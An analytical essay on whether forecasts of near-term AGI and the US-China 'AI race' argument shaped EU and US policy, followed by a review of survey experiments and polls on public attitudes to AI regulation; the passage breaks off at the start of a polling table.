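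Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose a lobbyist's memo turns up in a ministry's files in 90 per cent of cases where lobbying changed a law, and in 60 per cent of cases where it did not. Finding a memo then multiplies the odds that lobbying mattered by only 1.5, which would take someone from even odds to a probability of 60 per cent. Now suppose the law repeats the memo's unusual wording in 30 per cent of cases where lobbying mattered and 1 per cent where it did not. Finding that wording multiplies the odds by 30, which would take the same person from even odds to about 97 per cent. These numbers are invented, but evidence in real cases also varies in strength.

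Two claims about AI have left enough public records to check. Dates are often the best evidence, since a cause cannot come after its effect. One claim, which the president of the European Commission repeated in a speech, is that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. The other is that the United States is in an AI race with China.

### Where the Commission got its forecast

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen spoke at a conference in Brussels about the EU's next long-term budget. According to the published text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

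The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, used the EU's rules on access to documents to ask what the statement was based on. The Commission took about three months to reply, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The Commission cited its departments' professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four experts. Three run companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal professor who led the international safety report.

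Few other cases in this dispute offer such direct evidence. A public body confirmed that it had relied on the heads of AI companies for a forecast, so readers don't have to infer the link from similar wording. But the body also named Bengio, who does not run an AI company and had signed the 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause. An official who had read only Bengio could have written much the same sentence.

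The Commission also supplied its list after the speech, and officials looking for support for a sentence may find different sources from those the speechwriter had read. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reported that the ICCL had complained to the European Ombudsman about a Commission response that contained at least one link generated by ChatGPT. The Commission said its staff use AI under human oversight. References gathered with a chatbot would be poor evidence of what a speech was based on.

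### The scientists' letter and the answer to it

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). In the opening, the signatories called the executives' remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology"; *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025) reproduces the passage. They also wanted the Commission to examine companies' claims carefully in future and to seek impartial scientific evidence.

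The scientists named Amodei, Huang and Altman but left out Bengio and the scientific literature. This made their case look stronger than it was, because a mixed list of sources appeared purely commercial. They also overstated the lack of evidence. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims* summarises them as saying that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. METR had published its first time horizons two months before the speech. Those figures covered mostly software tasks and could not show that AI would soon reason like a person, but they were independent data pointing to fast progress.

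A Commission spokesperson replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only observing that progress had outpaced older forecasts. "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios," the spokesperson said, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The principle is sensible, and "approach" is weaker than "reach". But von der Leyen said "we expect", as people do when they make a forecast, and she gave one date and no alternative scenarios.

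### What changed in European policy

In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), Kris Shrishak of the ICCL, who signed the letter, and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argue that such claims spread from speeches into two Commission documents, the AI Continent plan and the Apply AI strategy. The forecast might also have affected the budget and the later proposal to delay parts of the AI Act.

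The budget is the weakest candidate. The forecast appeared in a speech about it, but von der Leyen's argument for a more flexible budget would have lost very little without the sentence about AI. She said that the EU commits 90 per cent of its budget from the start and that its flexible reserves come to less than 4 per cent. She gave AI as one example of why that is too rigid, followed immediately by storms, floods and heatwaves. Earlier in the speech she had described the scramble for money after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

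The dates are also evidence against the forecast having influenced the budget. Von der Leyen had promised a European competitiveness fund in July 2024, and the Commission had called for a simpler and more flexible budget in February 2025, three months before the speech. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of about 2 trillion euros for 2028 to 2034. In *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*, she promised more flexibility and more independence for Europe. According to Euronews (2025), the experience of her first term strongly shaped the plan. To show that the forecast mattered, a critic would need to find money that officials added to the budget after adopting the forecast and justified by it.

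The AI Continent plan is a better candidate. Shrishak and Birhane quote its statement that the next generation of models should bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The premise, or something close to it, thus appears in a formal policy document, alongside plans to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to build "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI. But the Commission published the plan in April 2025, before the speech, so the idea cannot have entered the plan through the speech.

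Officials also had other reasons to want the computing power. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had delivered a report on Europe's economic weakness that recommended expanding computing capacity. At a conference on the report's first anniversary, von der Leyen said that the Commission had wanted a "roadmap for action" from Draghi (*Opening keynote speech by President von der Leyen*). Officials also worried about dependence on American suppliers. Shrishak and Birhane mention that the Commission itself paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly 200 million euros for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. A government with these concerns might build data centres even if it expected AI to improve slowly. Belief in AGI probably influenced the kind and size of the centres more than the decision to build them, because a hospital or factory that wants to use existing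 models does not need a centre designed to train the largest new ones.

The companies whose leaders the Commission cited would not gain equally. Nvidia sells most of the chips these centres need, so Huang had the most direct interest in European governments believing the forecast. Anthropic and OpenAI would face new European competitors if the centres succeeded. Other people bear the burden of the centres' demand for electricity. Data centres used 22 per cent of all electricity in Ireland in 2024, and 48 per cent around Dublin in 2023.

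The Apply AI strategy, from October 2025, asks organisations to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions. Shrishak and Birhane see this "AI first" policy as taken from the industry's own strategy. The policy helps anyone who sells AI, but it concerns products that already exist, so a minister who thought AGI was a century away could support it. The strategy also encourages public bodies to buy European, which American companies would not have chosen.

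In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. More than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in July, and Draghi had called for a postponement at the anniversary conference in September. The Commission also said that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready. Industry clearly pressed for the delay, but its concerns were costs and competitiveness. Officials who expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026 would have had a reason to introduce the safeguards sooner.

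The proposal did not change the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had begun to apply that August. This is roughly the pattern that critics who warn of distraction describe, since rules about powerful models stayed in place while job applicants had to wait longer for protection. Nobody has yet produced a document in which an official gives AGI as the reason.

By the end of 2026 the forecast looks better than the scientists' letter suggested it would, though much depends on the meaning of "approach", for which von der Leyen gave no test. Models could complete much longer programming tasks than in May 2025, but they still fell short of human researchers at inventing a training method. Her critics' complaint about procedure was stronger, and it holds whether or not the forecast was right. The Commission should have been able to say in May 2025 which independent evidence it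 had weighed, without three months of searching.

### From a Chinese plan to an American slogan

The belief in a race with China is older and came from many more people. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it from 2017 to 2026, drawing on a then forthcoming study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and the article's author. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. The foundation also supports the journalism centre where the article's author is a resident. The article discloses that the foundation played a part in the history it describes, having funded research centres that influenced the Biden administration, and that it has close links with Anthropic.

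In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence and technology circles took notice at once. That year Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The episode is good evidence that a company promoted the premise together with the race, and that an official heard both and did not believe them.

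Other companies cited competition with China without mentioning AGI. Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, after the data firm Cambridge Analytica obtained the personal information of millions of Facebook users. He warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind Chinese competitors. Military suppliers, including Palantir and Scale AI, argued for more defence spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The increase alone does not show whether the companies' lobbying had an effect, because the Pentagon had its own reasons to watch China's army.

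A review from outside the industry, by He and Heeks, examined writing about an "AI cold war" and found that state officials and policy commentators did much to drive the idea, because they regard AI as vital to security and ideological competition. It also reports critics' charge that the idea promotes the commercial interests of technology firms and defence contractors. On this reading, the companies found a useful belief already spreading through the government and spread it further. That is still promotion, but it makes it much harder to tell what Washington would have thought without them.

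The best-documented step is from a commission's advice to the first broad controls on chips. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former head Eric Schmidt and including several industry figures, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Earlier measures had mostly targeted particular Chinese firms. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the new rules as a decisive shift towards restricting the computing power behind the most advanced AI. The administration tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024.

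Transformer relies on reporting by *Wired* to identify the people involved. Jason Matheny, who had worked at an Oxford institute that studied existential risk, served on the commission. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan became White House technology advisers. All three had connections to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded. These connections are a fairly convincing explanation of how the idea reached policy, but they involve researchers and a foundation rather than the companies' lobbyists.

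According to Transformer, concern about AGI was part of the motive for the controls, but that concern became much stronger after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a month after the controls. The administration's published reasons were mainly military, and military concerns alone could have led to the same rules. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in chips and some other technologies.

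### One race, opposite policies

Under Biden, some officials came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever had it first would gain a lasting advantage. If all three are true, the way to hold back a rival is to deny it computing power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces Axios reporters' account of their private conversations with Biden's senior officials, who cared about job losses and misinformation but always came back to the subject of China.

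Donald Trump also treated AI as a race with China, but used it to justify different policies. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the model proved Trump right, because the order had held American companies back with no regard for whether China would do the same. Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software, so winning requires selling as much of that technology as possible to almost everyone.

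Several of Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI is imminent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration still sped up permits for companies, put pressure on states over their laws and bought more AI. Companies had requested much of this for the AI Action Plan.

| Policy | Why the race was said to require it | Did it depend on AGI being near? | Effect on companies |
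|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, from October 2022 | China must not get the computing power | Partly, and more so after ChatGPT | Nvidia and AMD lost sales; American developers faced weaker rivals |
| Fewer rules for developers, from January 2025 | Rules slow America down | No | Most developers gained |
| Renewed chip sales to China, from summer 2025 | The world should run on American technology | No | Nvidia and AMD gained; Anthropic objected |
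| Refusal of a slowdown, September 2026 | A pause would endanger America's lead | No | The heads of leading developers had asked for one |

Belief in imminent AGI was stronger in Biden's White House than in Trump's, yet the policies that developers liked best came under Trump. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that this belief tilts policy towards industry. The comparison is imperfect, because the presidents differed in nearly everything else, including their general view of regulation. Appointments might also explain the difference. Krishnan had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI. People from those firms might have favoured light rules even if nobody had mentioned China.

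AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* points out that the Biden administration also intended to adopt AI widely and clear the way for new infrastructure while it limited exports. The AI race helped justify support for developers under both presidents, and only the policy on chips reversed.

Responsible Statecraft reported that the investor Marc Andreessen has said Washington policymakers who favour regulating AI change their position when he brings up China, and start saying that American companies must succeed. For process tracing, this testimony is better evidence than a coincidence of dates because it describes the step at which a policy option loses support. But Andreessen has money in AI companies and may overstate his own influence. Politicians can also agree with an investor in private and then vote differently.

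The argument has also come up in public disputes. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated reasons concerned the evidence for it and its focus on the largest models. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both said that America should win against China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats such exchanges as a sign that talk of an arms race has led politicians to sacrifice domestic rules. The parties do agree on competing with China, but Cruz opposed most AI regulation in any case, and Cantwell had sponsored bills on AI standards and deepfakes.

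### Anthropic against Nvidia

Companies that agree about the race with China have opposite interests in selling chips to it. Amodei has argued for years that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. In September 2025 he said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). The Trump administration was then planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell them there and take 15 per cent of the revenue.

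Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also resisted tighter controls. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, took a middle position at the same event as Amodei. She accepted that the government should restrict the most advanced chips but wanted foreign customers to build on American technology.

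Each position suits the company that holds it. Anthropic buys chips, and controls weaken Chinese developers that might undercut its models, while every sale the government blocks costs Nvidia money. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change in American policy partly to technology firms that had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls. A belief in imminent AGI therefore does not lead to a single "industry" policy. The companies' self-interest also does not settle which side is right. Sacks argued that Chinese companies denied American chips would learn to make their own, and someone with no financial interest in the answer could investigate that claim.

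The dispute has continued in Congress. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several bills on export controls, and another proposal, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify that their chips stay where the government has authorised them (Wired-Gov, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, 2026). By August the White House was considering a ban on openly released Chinese models, despite objections from Nvidia and others (Hess, *US still pinning down AI approach*, 2026). Belief in the race had not reduced American policy to a single option, even on the question where it mattered most.

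### How real the race is

"Race" can mean that Chinese and American companies are competing to build and sell the best models, that China's government is trying to reach AGI first, or that whoever reaches AGI first will stay ahead permanently. The evidence for these claims differs greatly, and politicians often switch between them without saying so.

The commercial competition is real. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that Chinese developers are still chasing the American leaders and that some American companies use openly released Chinese models. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) says that Chinese developers have recently closed the gap with substantial help from the Communist Party. NIPP (2026), a defence think tank, argues that technological competition follows from the two governments' opposed ideas of world order, which would mean the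 rivalry would exist even if American executives had never mentioned it.

Evidence that Beijing is racing towards AGI is much weaker. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on using AI across the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will explore development paths for general AI. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably need. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a congressional committee that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole are running "several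 different AI races".

Published plans are weak evidence about a government that can keep secrets, and China's priorities could change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race have not appeared so far, but warns that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted. Acting on the forecast could then make it come true.

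Nobody has experience of a permanent lead. The Lowy Institute's contributor doubts one is possible, because Chinese laboratories would probably follow soon after an American breakthrough, as other countries did with the atomic bomb. If the lead is temporary, arriving six months late looks much less catastrophic, and so does spending three months on a safety test.

Even a dangerous race is not necessarily a reason for fewer rules. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks the two superpowers are in a "barely controlled" race, but his paper for the Hoover Institution presents the lack of regulation and of an arms control agreement as part of the danger. The United States and the Soviet Union were widely seen as rivals when they signed their first limits on nuclear weapons in 1972.

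### The order that Trump postponed

In May 2026 a decision on AI oversight changed within a day, so there are unusually few steps to trace. Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, with the heads of AI companies around him. The order would have created a voluntary framework for companies to show new models to the government before release. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) attributes the order to concern that systems such as Anthropic's unreleased Mythos could threaten national security and the economy. Officials were reacting to what a finished model could do, so they did not need to accept anyone's forecast about AGI.

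Trump called off the signing ceremony hours before it was due to start. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Associated Press, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). Axios reported that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had spoken to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* that Zuckerberg and Sacks played a key role in the lobbying. Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed Trump to drop the order, according to PYMNTS.

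The calls came at the right moment, and the president gave a reason that companies had been giving for years. This is therefore the strongest American case of the argument about a race with China stopping a measure, at least for a time. But Axios's sources offered other explanations. One said that Trump "just hates regulation". An industry source questioned why the order gave a leading role to the Treasury, which has little experience with software flaws, when other agencies usually handle them. Companies were also divided, and many supported testing. Someone who wanted to stop the order could have cited China simply because it sounded better than a dispute over which department should be in charge.

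Trump signed an order twelve days later, on 2 June. It asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). Axios had described access of up to 90 days under the earlier text. Trump would probably not have signed anything if dislike of regulation had been the whole explanation. The objectors seem to have won a delay and a shorter review, which matters to a company that is losing sales while it waits, but they did not win the main point. Some of Trump's own staff had wanted the order, and Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that people saw the signing as a victory for Susie Wiles, his chief of staff.

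Both versions were voluntary. The signed order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The calls therefore cannot explain why the order lacked legal force, because the draft they interrupted lacked it too. To learn what happened to compulsory testing, a researcher would have to look at earlier drafts and meetings. Over the summer officials circulated another draft, for an industry self-regulatory organisation, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that it had stalled as well.

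By September the argument about China was working against some of the people who had helped to spread it. Amodei, Altman and leaders at Google supported a coordinated slowdown for safety, but Trump refused, treating AI as a contest with China that America had to dominate. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he and his allies dismissed the executives' fears as overblown or self-serving. A critic may suspect that the executives asked for a slowdown because they knew they would not get one. If they did want one, the argument that Altman had made to officials since 2017 had become an obstacle to it.

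Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, although a summit with Xi Jinping had made some progress, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October. That spring the two governments had been considering official talks about AI, with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leading for the Americans. Cooperation was therefore a real option with support inside the administration, and the president publicly rejected it. In Bachrach and Baratz's terms that was a decision, and supporters of cooperation can at least see who made it and dispute his reasons.

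## What experiments and surveys show about the public

Voters hear the same predictions about AI as presidents and commissioners do, and researchers can test how voters respond. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, so if the groups then answer differently, the messages are the likely cause. Lobbying records and official speeches rarely allow such a firm conclusion. However, participants in these experiments seldom have any power over policy.

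### Warnings of extinction and worries about the present

If future risks distract from present harms, as many critics argue, people who have just read about extinction should care less about biased software or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

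In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, most participants read five headlines, each with the opening lines of a story. One group read only about threats to human existence, another only about immediate dangers and a third only about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in tone.

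Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability that a difference this large would arise by chance if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it for the number of tests because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and some would look true by chance.

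| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
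| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people take extinction more seriously, but only by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7 per cent of its range. Most ratings of immediate harm rose slightly or barely changed. In the third study, people considered immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

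In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have less impact. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study did not reproduce it, but had no British participants, so the headlines could still have had this effect in Britain.

The third study found no significant effect on ratings of immediate harm, but it was large enough to rule out a big one. Its published figures imply that any fall in the three ten-point ratings was probably no more than about 0.2 points. Reading a few headlines about extinction therefore does very little, if anything, to make Americans less worried about present harms.

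However, the critics' argument is mostly about institutions, which have limited time. A person can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a parliament cannot spend the same day on two bills. Participants also answered just after brief exposure to the warnings, whereas officials have heard them for years from people they meet regularly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, says the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes the fairly modest claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

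### Searches, followers and grants

In late 2023, a contributor to an online forum for effective altruists looked outside the laboratory for signs that concern about existential risk had drawn attention or money away from present harms. Interest in existential risk had surged that spring, after GPT-4's release and the open letter calling for a pause. The contributor worked in AI governance and disclosed being closer to the people worried about extinction.

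Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and other immediate problems. The British summit that autumn fits the critics' view better, since three of its four roundtables on risk were about existential dangers. The author thought this was reasonable for an international meeting, because extinction would affect every country.

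Google searches gave mixed results. The author estimated how interest in other topics changed when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. For most topics the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The author concluded that interest in present harms had not fallen, with copyright as the only possible exception, but searches for "AI ethics" also fell slightly.

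These estimates depend on the assumption that nothing apart from general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which the author admits is false. A lawsuit by novelists, for example, could prompt searches for copyright in a week when extinction happened to be out of the news. Most searches for copyright also have nothing to do with AI.

Grant figures are more informative. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years in 2021 and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023, raising the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Its yearly support for the research institute DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. Prominent critics of AI's present harms also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the surge than before it.

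All of this could have happened even if talk of extinction did some harm. ChatGPT had increased interest in everything about AI, so present harms might have gained even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. The study also came only months after the surge, and foundations can take that long to approve a grant. Still, the study does refute the strongest predictions, that campaigners against present harms would soon lose their audience and funding.

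### Good news, bad news and the demand for rules

Much AI hype promises benefits, and longer messages about those benefits do change opinions. In May 2024 researchers gave one group of American adults a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. A second group read an equally long article about AI's dangers in the same areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI. The results, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, cover about 3,000 people.

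On a seven-point scale, the favourable article raised people's expectations of AI by 0.40 and the unfavourable one lowered them by 0.80. The unfavourable article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The favourable article increased support for developing AI but had no significant effect on support for regulation, which the researchers had expected it to reduce.

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they had read. Each article also combined several arguments, so it is impossible to tell which of them worked. In an earlier experiment that used single-sentence messages, 58 per cent of people who read no message supported developing AI, compared with 55 per cent of those who read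 that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity".

Favourable messages may have more effect when the subject is narrower. In one experiment, people who read a positive account of AI's effect on the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for technology that uses AI. This is closer to what critics fear, although a claim that AI saves energy is very different from a forecast that it will soon transform society.

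### Telling people that transformative AI is near

One experiment tested an idea very similar to the premise. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang divided 2,440 American adults into four groups, according to a summary of their work in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected transformative AI to cause job losses, with a different date for each group (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth read no forecast.

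The group that read about 2026 did not stand out, although it should have if belief in short timelines changes which policies people will accept. Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about job losses or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Menon and Zhang also found that the three groups that had read a forecast, when combined, worried more about unemployment than the control group but wanted the same policies.

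Participants may have accepted the forecast and seen no reason to change their minds about policy, or they may not have believed it. The second explanation is at least as likely. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), participants barely changed their estimates of when AI would automate jobs. Only the forecast for 2060 significantly increased worry about losing a job, and Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible. The experiment therefore shows that a paragraph about 2026 did not persuade many Americans in March 2024, but it is much weaker evidence about a minister who has already been persuaded.

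Most of the policies it covered were also ways of protecting workers. Critics of hype are more worried about subsidies for data centres and exemptions from the law, and a person could become more willing to accept either without changing their views on basic income.

### Arguments about a race

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes an early experiment on the argument about racing China. All participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a short news article, in one of three versions:

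- A senior national security official said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and called for using AI for the good of all people.

Participants said whether America should invest more in military AI even if that risked worsening the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. Only the Musk article, and not the official's call to stay ahead, clearly changed their answers. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent.

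This is weak evidence that talk of a race fails to persuade, because even the control group had read that a race was beginning, so the experiment could measure only the effect of a further argument. It is better evidence that people can accept the image of a race without favouring only one policy. Americans on average weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated, so many of them did not see investment and cooperation as alternatives.

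### What made legislators click

In a larger experiment in late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). Some emails told a story, some offered expert information and some just described the think tank. The stories and expert information were about either technological competition or ethics. One story described growing competition between the United States and China, and another described Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

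The researchers counted how many offices clicked on links or signed up for and attended an online seminar. Compared with the plain description, expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, a difference too small to show that stories worked better. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition. Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) adds that this was true of both parties. Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law were more likely to respond.

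The emails about China did not draw the most clicks, which suggests that the subject has no special power to seize officials' attention. But clicking takes almost no effort, and each office received only one version, so no legislator had to choose between China and Robert Williams. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, when few companies were telling state legislators to expect AGI soon. The experiment measured whether legislators would look into a subject, but the critics' claim is about which policy options remain under consideration after they do.

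*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023. Republicans and Democrats had fairly similar expectations of what AI would do, but Republicans were consistently less willing to regulate it or to support measures on unemployment, safety and fairness. Party therefore seems to affect which policies officials support more than their expectations do. The officials also felt unprepared to make decisions about AI, which would give influence to anyone who brought them a finished proposal.

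### Safety against the lead over China

Pollsters asked about the race more directly in 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China as a result. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Change Research published the survey itself, named no outside client and used the article to promote its data service.

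The same company had found in March 2025 that most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. People can want both the lead and the rules, and a pollster who asks about only one can make it look like the public's priority.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked how important it was for America to lead the world in AI, without mentioning any trade-offs. Pew, a non-partisan organisation funded mostly by the Pew Charitable Trusts, surveyed 3,488 adults in June. Forty-three per cent said it was extremely or very important, 34 per cent said somewhat important, and 22 per cent said not too important or not important at all. Support was much stronger among Republicans (54 per cent) than among Democrats (34 per cent), and among people over 65 (56 per cent) than among those under 30 (26 per cent).

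Pew also found that 36 per cent of Americans thought China was ahead in developing AI and only 12 per cent thought America was. Most specialists would say America is ahead. Americans have not given up on regulation despite this pessimism, which suggests that fear of falling behind is not enough to make people do so.

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published a poll on AI in October. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI and the protection of workers. About half considered promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per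 cent too slowly. People rated each goal separately, so the poll ranks the goals, but nobody had to sacrifice one for another.

An earlier Fox News poll asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. But "careful" is a flattering word, and few people will say they want something done carelessly. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of registered voters in a May 2026 Fox News poll considered federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65 per cent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 per cent thought it had done too much.

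None of these organisations found a majority willing to give up safeguards for speed, and that agreement is more convincing than any single percentage because they have different interests and asked different questions.

### The same ban with 63 per cent and 21 per cent support

The percentages depend heavily on the alternative pollsters offer. The clearest survey evidence is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which asked about some policies more than once, each time with a different alternative. The institute, which favours stronger rules for advanced AI, ran the poll itself, surveying 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels.

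| Policy | Alternative offered | For the policy | For the alternative |
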